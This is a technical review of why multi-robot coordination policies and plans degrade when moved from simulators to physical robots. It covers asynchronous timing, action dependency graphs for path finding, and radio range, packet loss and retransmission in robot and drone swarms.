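*Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes small wheeled robots that Tencent's robotics laboratory trained to build things together. The robots drive under hollow blocks to lift and carry them, and unfold ramps to reach a second floor. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. The policy received a small reward for each block in the right place and a large one for the finished building. At each time step, every robot chose one of eleven actions, such as moving forward, turning left or lifting a block. The training simulator, based on the physics engine pyBullet,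 took all the robots' actions at once and returned the next state.

The physical robots act asynchronously. Moving forward one block might take a second from rest but less if the robot is already moving, and a sequence that includes turns takes longer. Each robot finishes its current action before starting a new one. The same starting state and actions can therefore lead to a different next state than in training.

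To reproduce this, the researchers built a second simulator in Gazebo, in which the robots move continuously and act asynchronously. It was too slow for training, so they used it only for tests. In one task, the robots cooperated to build the letters TPX. In the other, two teams competed to build a two-storey structure, with enough material for only one to finish. The researchers trained each method three times from different random starting values and ran each policy for ten episodes in Gazebo. The table shows the success rates, counting the contest as a success if either team finished.

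| Training method | Letters, synchronous | Letters, asynchronous | Contest, synchronous | Contest, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.9% | 46.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| With random stops | 90.0% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| With restarts from asynchronous states | 98.5% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 53.3% |
| With both | 99.4% | 76.7% | 72.1% | 66.7% |

The plain policy built the letters almost every time in the synchronous simulator, but in only 14 of 30 episodes in the asynchronous one. Zhao and colleagues offer different timing as the main explanation, but the simulators also differ in other ways, such as whether motion is continuous or discrete. The team did not run Gazebo with synchronised moves, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from timing alone.

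### Restarting training from the unfamiliar states

To remedy this, the team had the policy practise from states it would otherwise never see, such as a half-finished building with one robot out of place. After training the policy in pyBullet, they ran it in Gazebo and recorded the runs. They divided three of these runs into five equal segments each and kept the first state of each segment, which gave 15 states. Then they trained the policy again in pyBullet, starting episodes from these states.

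These restarts raised the number of successful episodes on the letters from 14 to 20 out of 30. The random stops, a form of domain randomization, replaced 30 per cent of the actions in training with a stop so that robots sometimes fell behind. Used alone, they added one success, while the two methods together reached 23.

The rise from 14 to 23 successes in 30 episodes is larger than chance would usually produce, but the rise from 14 to 20 could be luck. The combination also made the results more consistent across the three policies. The published averages and spreads fit 2, 5 and 7 successes out of ten for the plain method's policies, and 7, 8 and 8 for the combination's.

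The remedy removes only part of the mismatch, because the second round of training is still synchronous. The policy learns to carry on when a teammate is in an unexpected place, but its teammates never arrive late during a move. The random stops give it some experience of late teammates, which may be why the two methods work better together. The starting states also came from the first policy's runs, and the retrained policy may get into different difficulties. The team collected those states in the same simulator they used for the test, so the gain might be smaller in an asynchronous system where they had not collected any.

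All these percentages compare one simulator with another. Zhao and colleagues call the difference the sim-to-real gap for simplicity, and the 20 per cent improvement in their abstract matches the rise from 46.7 to 66.7 per cent in Gazebo. They report that policies sent straight from the training simulator to the physical robots had a relatively low success rate, but give no figure. Their video shows the physical robots building the letters and competing. In both simulators and on the physical robots, they observed a robot entering the other team's area and raising a block to obstruct that team. The tactic transferred, but without a success rate for the physical robots, it is unclear how much the restarts helped there.

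### Making real vehicles move in step

Engineers can also make the physical vehicles behave more like the synchronous simulator. In *IDEA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two mechanisms to do this with two ground vehicles at Tongji University in Shanghai.

One mechanism is a closed-loop controller on each vehicle, which measures the vehicle's progress and corrects the motors to match the move the policy chose. The policy chooses from a short list of moves, such as 0.2 metres ahead, 0.1 metres back, or a turn of 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). On the real vehicles, a 0.2-metre move covered 0.194 metres on average. With three other training methods, the same move covered 0.134 to 0.145 metres, so after ten such moves a vehicle would be more than half a metre behind its simulated position. Liu and colleagues also derive a bound on how much such errors can reduce performance.

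The other mechanism is a "ready, then go" signal. One vehicle acts as coordinator. Before each move, every other vehicle messages the coordinator when it is ready. Once all are ready, the coordinator broadcasts a go signal, and the vehicles start together.

The team ran each method ten times on each of four tasks in which both vehicles had to reach their destinations: an open floor, a field of obstacles, a gate wide enough for one vehicle, and a maze. Of the comparison methods, DR (dynamics randomization) varies the simulator's physics during training, while RMA (rapid motor adaptation) and HIM (hybrid internal model) use the vehicle's recent motion to adapt during operation. Each cell in the table gives the average difference in the number of steps the two vehicles needed, then the number of trials with a collision, then the number that ran out of time.

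| Method | Open floor | Obstacles | Narrow gate | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 11.3 / 2 / 5 | 8.0 / 2 / 1 | 7.5 / 0 / 6 | 5.6 / 5 / 5 |
| RMA | 9.0 / 0 / 5 | 6.3 / 2 / 1 | 7.0 / 1 / 5 | 9.5 / 3 / 2 |
| HIM | 7.8 / 1 / 4 | 8.2 / 2 / 3 | 6.8 / 0 / 6 | 11.5 / 4 / 0 |
| IDEA | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 2 |

The step differences are zero by design, because neither vehicle can start a move until the other is ready. The collisions and timeouts are better evidence. IDEA had no collisions and 4 timeouts in 40 trials, while the other methods had 6 to 9 collisions and 13 to 17 timeouts each. Forty trials without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 7 per cent.

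The trials don't show which mechanism prevented the collisions, because Liu and colleagues did not test accurate moves and the signal separately. The comparison vehicles fell about 30 per cent short on each forward move, which could by itself explain many of their timeouts.

### What it costs to stay in step

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal makes tasks take longer, but do not report by how much. The extra time grows with the size of the team, because each step lasts as long as its slowest move. Suppose a move normally takes one second, but each vehicle has an independent 5 per cent chance of taking two. A single vehicle then averages 1.05 seconds per move, two vehicles in step average about 1.10 seconds, and 20 average about 1.64 seconds (1 + 1 − 0.95²⁰).

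Like Koord's barrier, the signal can stop the whole team if a "ready" message is lost or the coordinator breaks down. A lost "go" message is worse, because the coordinator moves and the other vehicle does not, which is the kind of mismatch the signal is meant to prevent. The paper describes no time limit and no rule for resending messages.

A time limit on each step keeps the team moving but lets the vehicles get out of sync. Rasda, Savić and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DotBot in the Warehouse*, using robots that cost about 40 euros each. The same planning code controls either a simulator or the real robots through one interface. At each step, the planner sends every robot to its next cell and waits until all have arrived or 8 seconds have passed. It then reads their positions and plans the next step.

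The team made 64 runs with four to ten robots on a grid of 25 cells, each 40 centimetres wide. With up to six robots, at least 95 per cent reached their goals, close to the share in simulation. With seven, eight, nine and ten robots, the share fell to 90, 87, 78 and 69 per cent. In simulation, it was 93.3 per cent with ten robots.

Rasda and colleagues attribute the gap to two causes. Wear and uneven battery charge slowed some robots, and faster neighbours collided with them. Lost radio packets left some robots without a command, so they fell behind. Runs with ten real robots averaged 9.3 steps, compared with 6.9 in simulation. The step counts understate the delay, because a step on the real robots could last up to 8 seconds.

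### Enforcing the order of moves

Vehicles need to wait for each other only where their paths meet. If a planner has worked out the paths in advance, software can enforce the order in which vehicles use each shared place and leave the exact times open.

Multi-agent path finding, or MAPF, is the problem of finding such paths. The planner divides the floor into cells and time into steps. In each step, a robot stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one. No two robots may be in the same cell at the same step or swap cells. The plan is correct only if all the robots keep to the timetable.

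Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, presented a framework for carrying out such plans when robots slow down unexpectedly. Its central idea, the action dependency graph, has since become a common way to execute these plans on robots. Each node of the graph is one action, such as robot A moving from cell 1 to cell 2. An edge from one action to another means that the second may start only after the first has finished. The graph has two kinds of edge:

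- Type 1 edges join successive actions of the same robot, so that it follows its own path in order.
- Type 2 edges join actions of different robots that use the same cell. They run from the move that leaves the cell to the later move that enters it.

*Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (Dunkel, 2024) describes how to construct the graph. For every move into a cell, the program adds a Type 2 edge for each move by another robot that leaves the same cell at the same time step or earlier. During execution, a server keeps the graph. Each robot reports when it has finished an action, and the server sends out an action once everything that must come before it has finished.

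### Two robots at one crossing

Suppose robots A and B must both pass through a crossing one cell wide, and each move takes one second. A drives into the crossing from the west in the first second and leaves to the east in the next. B waits to the south for two seconds, then drives into the crossing and leaves to the north.

The graph has a Type 1 edge between A's two moves and another between B's two moves. One Type 2 edge runs from A leaving the crossing to B entering it. Suppose something blocks A, so A starts two seconds late.

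| Move | Planned time | A is 2 s late, robots follow the clock | A is 2 s late, robots follow the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A enters the crossing | 0–1 s | 2–3 s | 2–3 s |
| A leaves the crossing | 1–2 s | 3–4 s | 3–4 s |
| B enters the crossing | 2–3 s | 2–3 s | 4–5 s |
| B leaves the crossing | 3–4 s | 3–4 s | 5–6 s |

If the robots follow the clock, both drive into the crossing between the second and third seconds and collide. If they follow the graph, B avoids the collision by waiting until A reports that it has left the crossing, so B also finishes two seconds late.

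The times come from a simple rule. An action starts when the last of the actions before it has finished, and it finishes after its own duration:

start(*v*) = max finish(*u*), taken over all actions *u* with an edge to *v*

finish(*v*) = start(*v*) + duration(*v*)

Because the rule takes the maximum, spare time in the plan absorbs delay. If the plan had brought B to the crossing three seconds after A left, A's two-second delay would not have affected B. If the gap had been one second, B would have been delayed by one second. If B is late instead, A is not delayed, because no edge runs from B's moves to A's.

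Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025), in *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, use this rule to predict when the plan will end and update the prediction whenever a robot reports a finished action. They state that the graph keeps the robots safe for any finite delay, provided the original plan contains no collisions and no group of robots moving in a closed ring. In such a ring, each robot would wait for the next one to leave, and none could start.

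Planned waiting times are unnecessary. In the example, the plan makes B stand still for two seconds. Dunkel proved that such waits don't affect the order of moves, because any robot that needs B's cell must wait for B to move out of it anyway. Without the planned wait, B can start as soon as the crossing is free, which is after 1.5 seconds if A gets through in that time.

The alternative is to keep the timed schedule and add a margin. In *Combining High Level Scheduling and Low Level Control to Manage Fleets*, Roselli, Zhang and Åkesson (2025) scheduled robots in a simulated factory with 20 seconds between any two that used the same place. In a small test with four robots, delays averaged between 0 and 5 seconds and reached almost 8 seconds for one robot, mainly because robots needed time to turn 180 degrees. The margin was long enough, but it can add up to 20 seconds of waiting at each shared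 place even when no robot is late, and a delay of 30 seconds would exceed it. Roselli and colleagues therefore also gave each robot a controller that avoids the others. When they replaced it with one that ignored the others, robots collided at intersections.

### How a delay spreads

Under the graph, one late robot can delay many others. If robot B is late and C must wait for B, and D for C, the delay passes along the chain until some robot has enough spare time to absorb it. Zahrádka and colleagues note that in extreme cases the delay can reach the whole fleet.

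Robots that follow each other closely also lose time when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose ten robots stand in a queue and the plan moves them all forward one cell in the same second. Under the graph, each robot may start only when the one ahead has completely left its cell, so the tenth starts nine seconds late. For this reason, Zahrádka and his co-authors accept only plans in which a cell stays empty for one step before the next robot enters.

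The fixed order can also waste time. If A is stuck for a minute, B waits for a minute beside an empty crossing. Several later versions of the graph let the server reverse a Type 2 edge, so that B goes first and A waits. The server must check that the new graph has no cycle, because the robots in a cycle would wait for each other forever.

Sometimes changing the order doesn't help. Suppose A and B must drive in the same direction along a narrow corridor, and B's destination is at the far end. If B goes first, it parks in A's way. If A is badly delayed, the only improvement is a new, longer path for A.

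Replanning is slow, so Zahrádka and colleagues start a new plan only when some robot faces a wait more than two seconds longer than originally planned. They tested this in a simulator in which an intruder blocked one robot for seven seconds. The condition for replanning was met in about a third of the runs. In those runs, the robots' total travel time on three of the four maps was lower than when the server replanned at a random moment, and on the fourth map it was equal.

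### Errors that the order does not prevent

The graph protects robots from errors in timing, but it treats each robot as a point that is either in a cell or not. A real robot has width and does not stop exactly at the centre of its cell.

The spare room can be small. In *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024), eight robots, each about 0.23 by 0.2 metres, followed the graph through cells 0.3 metres wide, which left each robot 3.5 centimetres at the front and back. Two robots facing each other in neighbouring cells touch if their errors add up to 7 centimetres, even though both have obeyed the graph. Each robot's diagonal is about 30.5 centimetres, slightly more than the cell's width, so turning on the spot would briefly take it into the next cell. The robots' wheels let them move sideways without turning, and motion-capture cameras gave their positions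 accurately. A car needs much more room, because it cannot turn on the spot and its body sweeps across the inside of a bend.

The graph also depends on correct reports. In a demonstration by Zahrádka and colleagues with seven physical robots, each robot estimated its own position from its wheels and floor markers. The server received only messages that actions were complete, not the robots' positions. If a robot stops 10 centimetres short because its position estimate is wrong, it still reports that it has arrived. The server then releases a cell that part of the robot may still occupy.

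People and other obstacles do not appear in the graph either. In the same demonstration, a robot whose bumper touched something stopped for five seconds before continuing. If a robot breaks down permanently, every robot that depends on it waits until someone intervenes or the server makes a new plan.

Learned policies can use the graph only if they produce whole paths in advance. The policy in *Social Behavior* produces them on a discrete map, where every robot moves perfectly, and the software builds the graph from those paths. The craft robots and the vehicles in IDEA choose each move from what they observe at that moment, so they have no complete plan to build a graph from.

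### What different finishing times cost in SMART

Timing errors make journeys longer because the graph turns them into waiting. Researchers can measure this in SMART, a physics-based simulator for fleets of up to thousands of robots. SMART converts a plan into an action dependency graph and sends the actions to simulated robots, modelling their acceleration, controllers and message delays. It then records when the robots arrive.

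*Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used SMART to compare planners that model motion at different levels of detail. The simulated robots were 0.35 metres wide and moved between one-metre cells, which left them far more spare room than the physical robots had with 0.3-metre cells. The simulated robots could drive at up to 0.5 metres per second, accelerate at up to 0.4 metres per second squared, and turn on the spot at 30 degrees per second.

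At these limits, a robot crosses a cell in 2 seconds at full speed, or in 3.25 seconds if it starts and ends at rest. A quarter turn takes 3 seconds. A standard planner counts ten steps for a robot that drives ten cells in a straight line, and also for one that drives ten cells in a staircase pattern with a turn after every cell. The straight journey takes about 21 seconds and the staircase about 60, even with no other robot in the way.

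Planners that took turns into account cut the average travel time by 27 to 33 per cent compared with the standard model. Including speed and acceleration cut it by a further 17 to 20 per cent. These planners beat the standard model even when its plan was the best possible by its own measure. The number of steps in a plan predicted the actual travel time with an average error of about 18 per cent. Adding the number of turns reduced the error to 7 per cent.

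Modelling motion in more detail makes planning harder. With 60 seconds to plan, modelling turns cut the largest number of robots the planner could handle by up to 40 per cent. In the warehouse layout, adding speed and acceleration to the model gave little improvement over modelling turns alone, possibly because the robots' paths there shared fewer cells. The team also tried planners that tolerate a fixed number of steps of delay for every robot, but these did worse as the floor became crowded.

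These results come from simulation, so they compare a simple model of motion with a more detailed one. Yan also led a study that included physical robots, *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a neural network on 28,177 graphs from runs in SMART to predict when each action in a graph will finish. In new simulated runs, including maps and fleet sizes not used in training, its predictions were wrong by about 2 to 6 per cent on average.

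For the physical tests, they used seven small robots on a grid of 24 cells, each 0.3 metres wide. The controllers, cell size and message delays differed from those in SMART, so they first trained the network further on 80 physical runs. On 20 other physical runs, the average error was 9.3 per cent. They attribute the larger error to noisier motion and the small number of physical runs. They do not report the error without the extra training, which would have shown how well the simulated timing carried over by itself.

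The predictions were still good enough to be useful. The team used them to choose paths and to decide which robot should go first at shared cells. On an open floor, the robots' travel times totalled 94.8 seconds on average, 15.3 per cent less than the 111.9 seconds for a planner that counted steps. On a layout with narrow passages, the total fell from 207.4 to 193.2 seconds, or 6.8 per cent. The team tested only ten sets of starting points and destinations on each layout. In the narrow layout, the totals varied by about 70 seconds from one set to another, so the 14-second gain there is uncertain.

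## Communication range and lost messages

Vehicles depend on messages to reserve paths, report finished moves or receive a "go" signal. Physical radios deliver messages far less regularly than most simulators do, so vehicles can have conflicting information about where their teammates are even when their processors and motors work exactly as simulated.

### The fixed radius

Simulators usually model radio with one setting, the communication range. A vehicle inside this radius receives every message instantly and in full, and one outside it receives nothing. The swarm simulator ARGoS sets the radius to 3 metres by default. *SwarmUpdate* (Geng, Givigi and colleagues, 2025) kept this default in its simulations of software updates spreading through up to 500 drones.

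Some teams add random losses. Geng and his co-authors set ARGoS to drop up to 75 per cent of packets. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) describes tests with up to 100 simulated robots and a loss probability of 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Each run has a single loss rate, which leaves out most of the variation between radio links.

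According to *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), researchers evaluate nearly all learned methods for cooperation as if messages were instant, lossless and unlimited in size. The paper gives 5 to 30 per cent packet loss and 50 to 500 ms of latency as typical between robots. Experiments with physical robots can also miss these problems. *Communication Reduction via Semantic-Based Encoding in DMPC Using LSTMs* (2026) points out that many teams run every robot's planner on external computers, so the messages between planners never travel by radio.

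### How range depends on the surroundings

A radio signal weakens as it travels. Engineers measure this path loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB means a tenfold drop in power. The log-distance model gives the loss at distance *d*:

PL(*d*) = PL(*d*₀) + 10 *η* log₁₀(*d* / *d*₀)

PL(*d*₀) is the loss at a short reference distance *d*₀, usually 1 metre. The exponent *η* is 2 in empty space and usually higher where the ground, buildings or trees obstruct the signal.

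In *DCP and VarDis*, Pell and Willig (2024) used this model to simulate Wi-Fi between drones, with a path loss of 40 dB at 1 metre and an exponent of 2.25. They defined the range as the distance within which a drone loses fewer than 10 per cent of short packets, which came to 255 metres. The path loss at that distance is 40 + 22.5 × log₁₀(255), or about 94 dB.

Suppose the same drones fly where the path-loss exponent is 2.7. Their radios still tolerate 94 dB of loss, so their range is the distance *d* at which 40 + 27 × log₁₀(*d*) equals 94, about 100 metres. A swarm with 200 metres between neighbours would be fully connected in the simulator, but at this site no drone would receive messages from any other.

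Packet loss also rises gradually at the edge of the range. In Pell and Willig's simulations, a link lost 10 per cent of packets at 255 metres, 20 per cent at 263, 50 per cent at 273 and 80 per cent at 280. By the formula, the signal weakens by only 0.9 dB between 255 and 280 metres, which is enough to turn a good link into a nearly useless one.

Outdoors, the signal strength varies by much more than that. Waves reflected from the ground or buildings can cancel the direct wave, causing deep, brief drops called fades. Pell and Willig left fades out to concentrate on their protocol, arguing that a swarm flying high with weak transmitters receives few reflections. This argument does not apply to cars or to drones taking off.

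A simulator can replace a fixed communication radius with a connection probability that falls with distance. *COSMO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for robots that build maps together, does this with a curve based on recorded Wi-Fi data. According to its documentation, the model ignores physical interference and message latency.

### Vehicles that disturb each other's messages

A transmitter can affect receivers that are too far away to decode its messages. In Pell and Willig's simulations, a drone could detect a signal from up to 294 metres away, although it could decode very little beyond 280. A drone 290 metres away can rarely deliver a message, but it can make other drones wait for a free channel or corrupt a message from another drone. The fixed-radius model omits both effects.

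Radio messages can collide even when every radio checks that the channel is free before sending. Suppose drones A, B and C fly in a line, with 263 metres between neighbours. A and C are 526 metres apart and cannot hear each other, so they may transmit at the same moment, and B then loses both messages. Position reports are usually broadcast, and receivers do not acknowledge broadcasts, so neither A nor C finds out about the loss.

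Pell and Willig simulated a line of 17 drones in which each drone passed on updates from the first. Each link lost 20 per cent of packets. If distance were the only cause of loss and each drone sent each update once, an update would survive all 16 links with probability 0.8¹⁶, so about one in 36 would reach the last drone. In the simulation, only about one in 405 did when the drones transmitted 10 times a second, and one in 525 when they transmitted 20 times a second. Pell and Willig attribute such shortfalls to collisions, which become more frequent as drones transmit more often.

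Adding vehicles also lengthens delays. In another simulation, the drones formed a square grid and each produced a new value every 0.3 seconds on average. With 10 per cent loss per link, a value took 2.3 seconds on average to cross a grid of 81 drones and 6.7 seconds to cross one of 169. The delay almost tripled, although the route grew only from 16 links to 24, because each drone had more values to pass on and limited room for them in its packets.

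On a private 5G network, a base station decides which robots may transmit in each half-millisecond slot. This avoids most collisions, but robots with data to send must queue. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Network-in-the-Loop at Scale* that the fast simulators used for training typically give each message a fixed delay or an independent random one. On a real network, a robot waiting behind its teammates' traffic sends or receives several late messages in a row.

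The average loss rate is a poor guide to how long a robot can go unheard. Suppose a drone reports its position ten times a second and loses 10 per cent of its reports. If the losses are independent, losing ten in a row is almost impossible (a probability of 0.1¹⁰). If the link instead fails completely for one second in every ten, the average loss is the same, but no reports arrive for a full second each time.

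Zhang and his colleagues compared models by the age of each robot's newest delivered report. Drawing each delay independently made very old reports about three times too rare, even when the delays came from their own detailed network model. They used ns-3, an established network simulator, as the reference, so the comparison does not measure errors in ns-3 itself.

### Resending turns loss into delay

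A radio can resend a message until the receiver acknowledges it, but each attempt takes time and occupies the channel that others need. Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues measured this effect at the University of Cambridge in *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies* (2021), using five Raspberry Pi computers placed 2 to 10 metres apart in a laboratory, running ROS 2 and communicating directly over Wi-Fi. The radios worked at up to 20 metres even with other Wi-Fi traffic nearby, so under the fixed-radius model every message would have arrived.

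With default settings and 200 messages a second, only 44 per cent of messages arrived. By default, ROS 2 sent a separate copy to each receiver, and the Wi-Fi hardware resent an unacknowledged packet up to seven times. Even at 20 messages a second, delays varied so much that some were longer than the interval between the robots' decisions.

The team then switched to multicast, in which one transmission serves all receivers. It also limited the hardware to one retry and relied on ROS 2's own reliability mechanism. About 84 per cent of messages arrived within 20 ms, and the rest never arrived. The team seems to have measured this at about 60 messages a second, close to the load its robots produce, so the rise from 44 to 84 per cent reflects lighter traffic as well as better settings.

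These measurements date from 2021 and use small messages. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems*, tested larger messages, such as camera images and lidar scans, between two computers. They sent 10,000 messages of each size without resending any. In two of the tests, they deliberately dropped a small share of the packets. The table shows the percentage of messages that arrived.

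| Message size | Cable | Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi, 0.1% of packets dropped | Wi-Fi, 1% of packets dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 KB | 100 | 99 | 97 | 77 |
| 132 KB | 100 | 97 | 88 | 37 |
| 330 KB | 100 | 97 | 73 | 9 |

Large messages fail more often because the network splits them into packets of at most 1,500 bytes and the receiver needs every packet. If 1 per cent of packets are lost, a 33 KB message, which takes about 22 packets, arrives complete with probability 0.99²², or 80 per cent. A 330 KB message takes about 220 packets, and the probability falls to 11 per cent. A simulator that applies one loss rate to all messages therefore drops too many position reports or too few images.

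ROS 2 can also resend lost messages itself. The sender periodically announces which messages it has stored, the receiver lists the ones it is missing, and the sender transmits those again. By default the announcements come every 3 seconds. If a report of an obstacle is lost, the replacement may come almost 3 seconds later, by which time a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second has travelled nearly 15 metres.

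Storing unsent messages during an outage can delay recovery. Lee and co-authors cut the link for 10 seconds while a computer was sending 30 images a second. The sender stored about 300 images and transmitted them in a burst when the link returned. The burst filled the channel, and the receiver got as few as 5 images a second for some time afterwards. When the sender could store only 10 images, the rate quickly returned to 30.

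The team's remedy uses only standard settings. It keeps each message fragment within one packet, announces stored messages at twice the publishing rate, and matches the size of the message store to the link's capacity. In a test with one sender, one receiver and 20 per cent of packets dropped, 256 KB messages still arrived 30 times a second with an average latency of 44 ms, while the default settings failed completely. Several vehicles sharing the channel would reach its limit sooner.

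Engineers can also calculate such delays in advance. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) presents a method for deriving the distribution of resending delays from the packet loss rate, and reports checks of the method in 270 scenarios.

Flights over mobile networks also show delay replacing packet loss. In *AQUILA* (2025), a fixed-wing drone connected to an LTE network climbed in a spiral to 500 metres over city and suburban areas and lost no packets at any altitude. LTE resends damaged data automatically, so a weak signal caused jitter and sudden jumps in latency instead. A simulator that represents a weak signal only by dropping messages would get both the loss and the delay on this link wrong. But resending has limits. In the flights for *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), some links became unavailable as a drone flew away from a 5G base station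 and a set of mesh radios.

Whether to resend a lost message depends on its content. A position sent ten times a second is soon out of date, so the next report is more useful than a late copy of the last one. A claim on a delivery point or a "go" signal would otherwise be sent only once, so the sender has to repeat it until it arrives.

### The same software in a digital twin and outdoors

The AERPAW testbed at North Carolina State University lets researchers test how well a radio model carries over to real flights. Experimenters first develop their software in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the outdoor site. AERPAW's staff then move the software to the physical drones and radios in the same containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. According to *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (Fahim Raouf, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the twin simulates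 only the drones' frames, the radios and the path of the signals between them. The virtual and physical drones run identical autopilot firmware, so they respond to commands in the same way.

In late 2023, AERPAW held a student competition called AFAR ("AERPAW Find a Rover"). The organisers hid a ground vehicle that transmitted a continuous radio signal, and each team programmed a drone to find it from the signal's strength. The search area was a rectangle with sides of 270 to 300 metres. Teams had to give one estimate of the vehicle's location after three minutes and another after ten. The five finalists were each tested with the vehicle in three hiding places, the third of which was outside the area where the drone could fly.

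In *A UAV-assisted Wireless Localization Challenge on AERPAW*, Kudyba, Mandapaka and colleagues (2024) judge the digital twin's drones to be quite accurate and its radio much less so. The twin used free-space path loss plus 10 dB of random noise, while outdoors the signal often dropped by 30 to 40 dB. By the log-distance formula with an exponent of 2.25, a 30 dB fade cuts a link's range from 255 metres to about 12 metres.

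The New York University team used the twin to choose the settings of its search algorithm. The University of North Texas team noticed that the twin's signals were too clean, and it averaged eight readings at a time to suppress noise. The University of Georgia team measured signal dropouts with radios in its laboratory and built a filter to discard the dropouts. The table gives each team's average estimation error in metres.

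| Team | Twin, 3 minutes | Field, 3 minutes | Twin, 10 minutes | Field, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 28.8 | 107.7 | 2.6 | 68.3 |
| North Texas | 32.2 | 62.0 | 27.7 | 47.8 |
| Georgia | 170.2 | 170.7 | 29.6 | 66.6 |

New York University won both categories in the twin, where its final error was about a tenth of the others'. Outdoors, its final error was 26 times as large, and the team came last of the three on the final estimate. North Texas, which had prepared for noise that the twin did not contain, won both categories outdoors. New York University's three-minute estimates outdoors were about as good as always guessing the middle of a square with sides of 285 metres, which gives an average error of about 109 metres if the rover can be anywhere in it.

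The ranking is uncertain because each team flew only three times outdoors. New York University finished less than 2 metres behind Georgia and had the best final estimate at the hardest hiding place. New York University's loss of accuracy is much clearer, since its final error was at most 3.1 metres in every run in the twin and at least 64 metres in every field run.

Gürses, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Twins and Testbeds for Supporting AI Research with Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, tried to reduce this mismatch with field data. They developed two methods for locating the rover, one statistical and one using a neural network, and both had very large errors on the outdoor measurements. They then adjusted their simulator to the teams' flight logs, which contained fades of up to 60 dB, and developed the methods again. The errors fell, but the logs used for adjustment and testing came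 from the same competition, so the gain at a new site might be smaller.

AFAR shows what happens to software tuned to a radio model when little besides the radio changes. A coordination program is also tuned to a radio model if its waiting time or spacing was chosen in a fixed-radius simulator. However, AFAR involved one drone that used the radio as a sensor, so it does not measure how a team copes with lost messages.

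### When the neighbour list is wrong

Most coordination programs keep a list of neighbours with the last known position of each. The list may omit a vehicle that is still nearby or include one that has left or broken down.

A stale entry causes errors even when the neighbour is on the list. In Koord's LineForm, each drone flies to the midpoint between its neighbours, so a drone with old positions flies to the midpoint of where they used to be. If a program removes a silent drone and closes the gap in the formation, another drone may fly into the place where the silent one still hovers. Treating a departed vehicle as still present is safer but slower. In Task, a vehicle that left without giving up its route would keep that path closed to everyone else.

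Programs usually remove a neighbour after hearing nothing from it for a set time. Suppose each drone reports ten times a second and its neighbours remove it after a fixed number of missed reports in a row. The table shows how often they would wrongly remove a working drone at Pell and Willig's distances, assuming that losses are independent.

| Distance | Reports lost | Removal after 3 missed reports | Removal after 10 missed reports |
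|---|---|---|---|
| 255 m | 10% | Every 2 minutes | Practically never |
| 263 m | 20% | Every 16 seconds | Every 2 weeks |
| 273 m | 50% | Every 1.6 seconds | Every 3 minutes |
| 280 m | 80% | Every second | Every 5 seconds |

A longer limit on missed reports prevents most false removals, but waiting for ten missed reports takes a second, and two drones closing at 5 metres per second get 5 metres nearer in that time. No limit works well for a link at the edge of the range, where a few metres of drift completely change how many messages arrive. In a simulator with a fixed communication radius and no message loss, both limits appear to work perfectly.

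Time limits also affect which drone leads a swarm. In SwarmUpdate, the drones appoint a new leader if the old one stops responding. If the old leader has only lost radio contact, the swarm may end up with two leaders. Geng and his co-authors report that no time limit expired in their simulations, even when they dropped up to 75 per cent of packets, so those runs never exercised the recovery code that a long outage in the field would trigger.

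*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes a similar case. Engineers commonly program a robot to slow to a safe stop when it has received no messages for some time. This protects the robot, but it can widen the gap because the stop never occurs in a simulator with perfect communication.

Communication may also work in only one direction. In the fixed-radius model, if vehicle A receives B's messages, B also receives A's. On a physical link, a transmitter close to B can drown out A's messages while A still receives B's. A trained policy that combines its neighbours' messages is sensitive to such changes in the set of neighbours. In later trials with robots, the Cambridge group found that success fell somewhat when this set differed from training.

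One remedy is to let vehicles detect which updates they have missed. In Pell and Willig's protocol, VarDis, each drone's regular broadcasts include the version numbers of the values it holds, and a neighbour with an older version requests the newer one. In the line of 17 drones with 20 per cent loss per link, practically every update reached the last drone with VarDis, compared with one in 405 without it. VarDis cannot help a drone that has lost contact with all the others.

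### Putting the radio into the simulator

Network emulation narrows the gap by placing a model of the radio between the vehicles' programs, without changing the application code. When a simulated drone sends a message, the emulator calculates the signal strength from the drones' current positions in the physics simulator, then delivers, delays or drops the message accordingly.

*Advancing Experimental Platforms for UAV Communications* (Moore, Abdalla and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of radio emulation in AERPAW. The simplest passes on whole packets, the next reproduces the radio signal in software, and the deepest connects physical radios by cable to a machine that imitates the air between them.

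Moore and his colleagues used the twin to fly a virtual base station between two users on the ground. As it moved away from one user, its radio switched to a slower, more robust way of encoding data, and the user's data rate fell from about 25 to 17 megabits per second. Latency began to increase beyond about 150 metres. At the farthest point, one user briefly lost the connection, which is the only one of these effects that a fixed communication radius would have reproduced.

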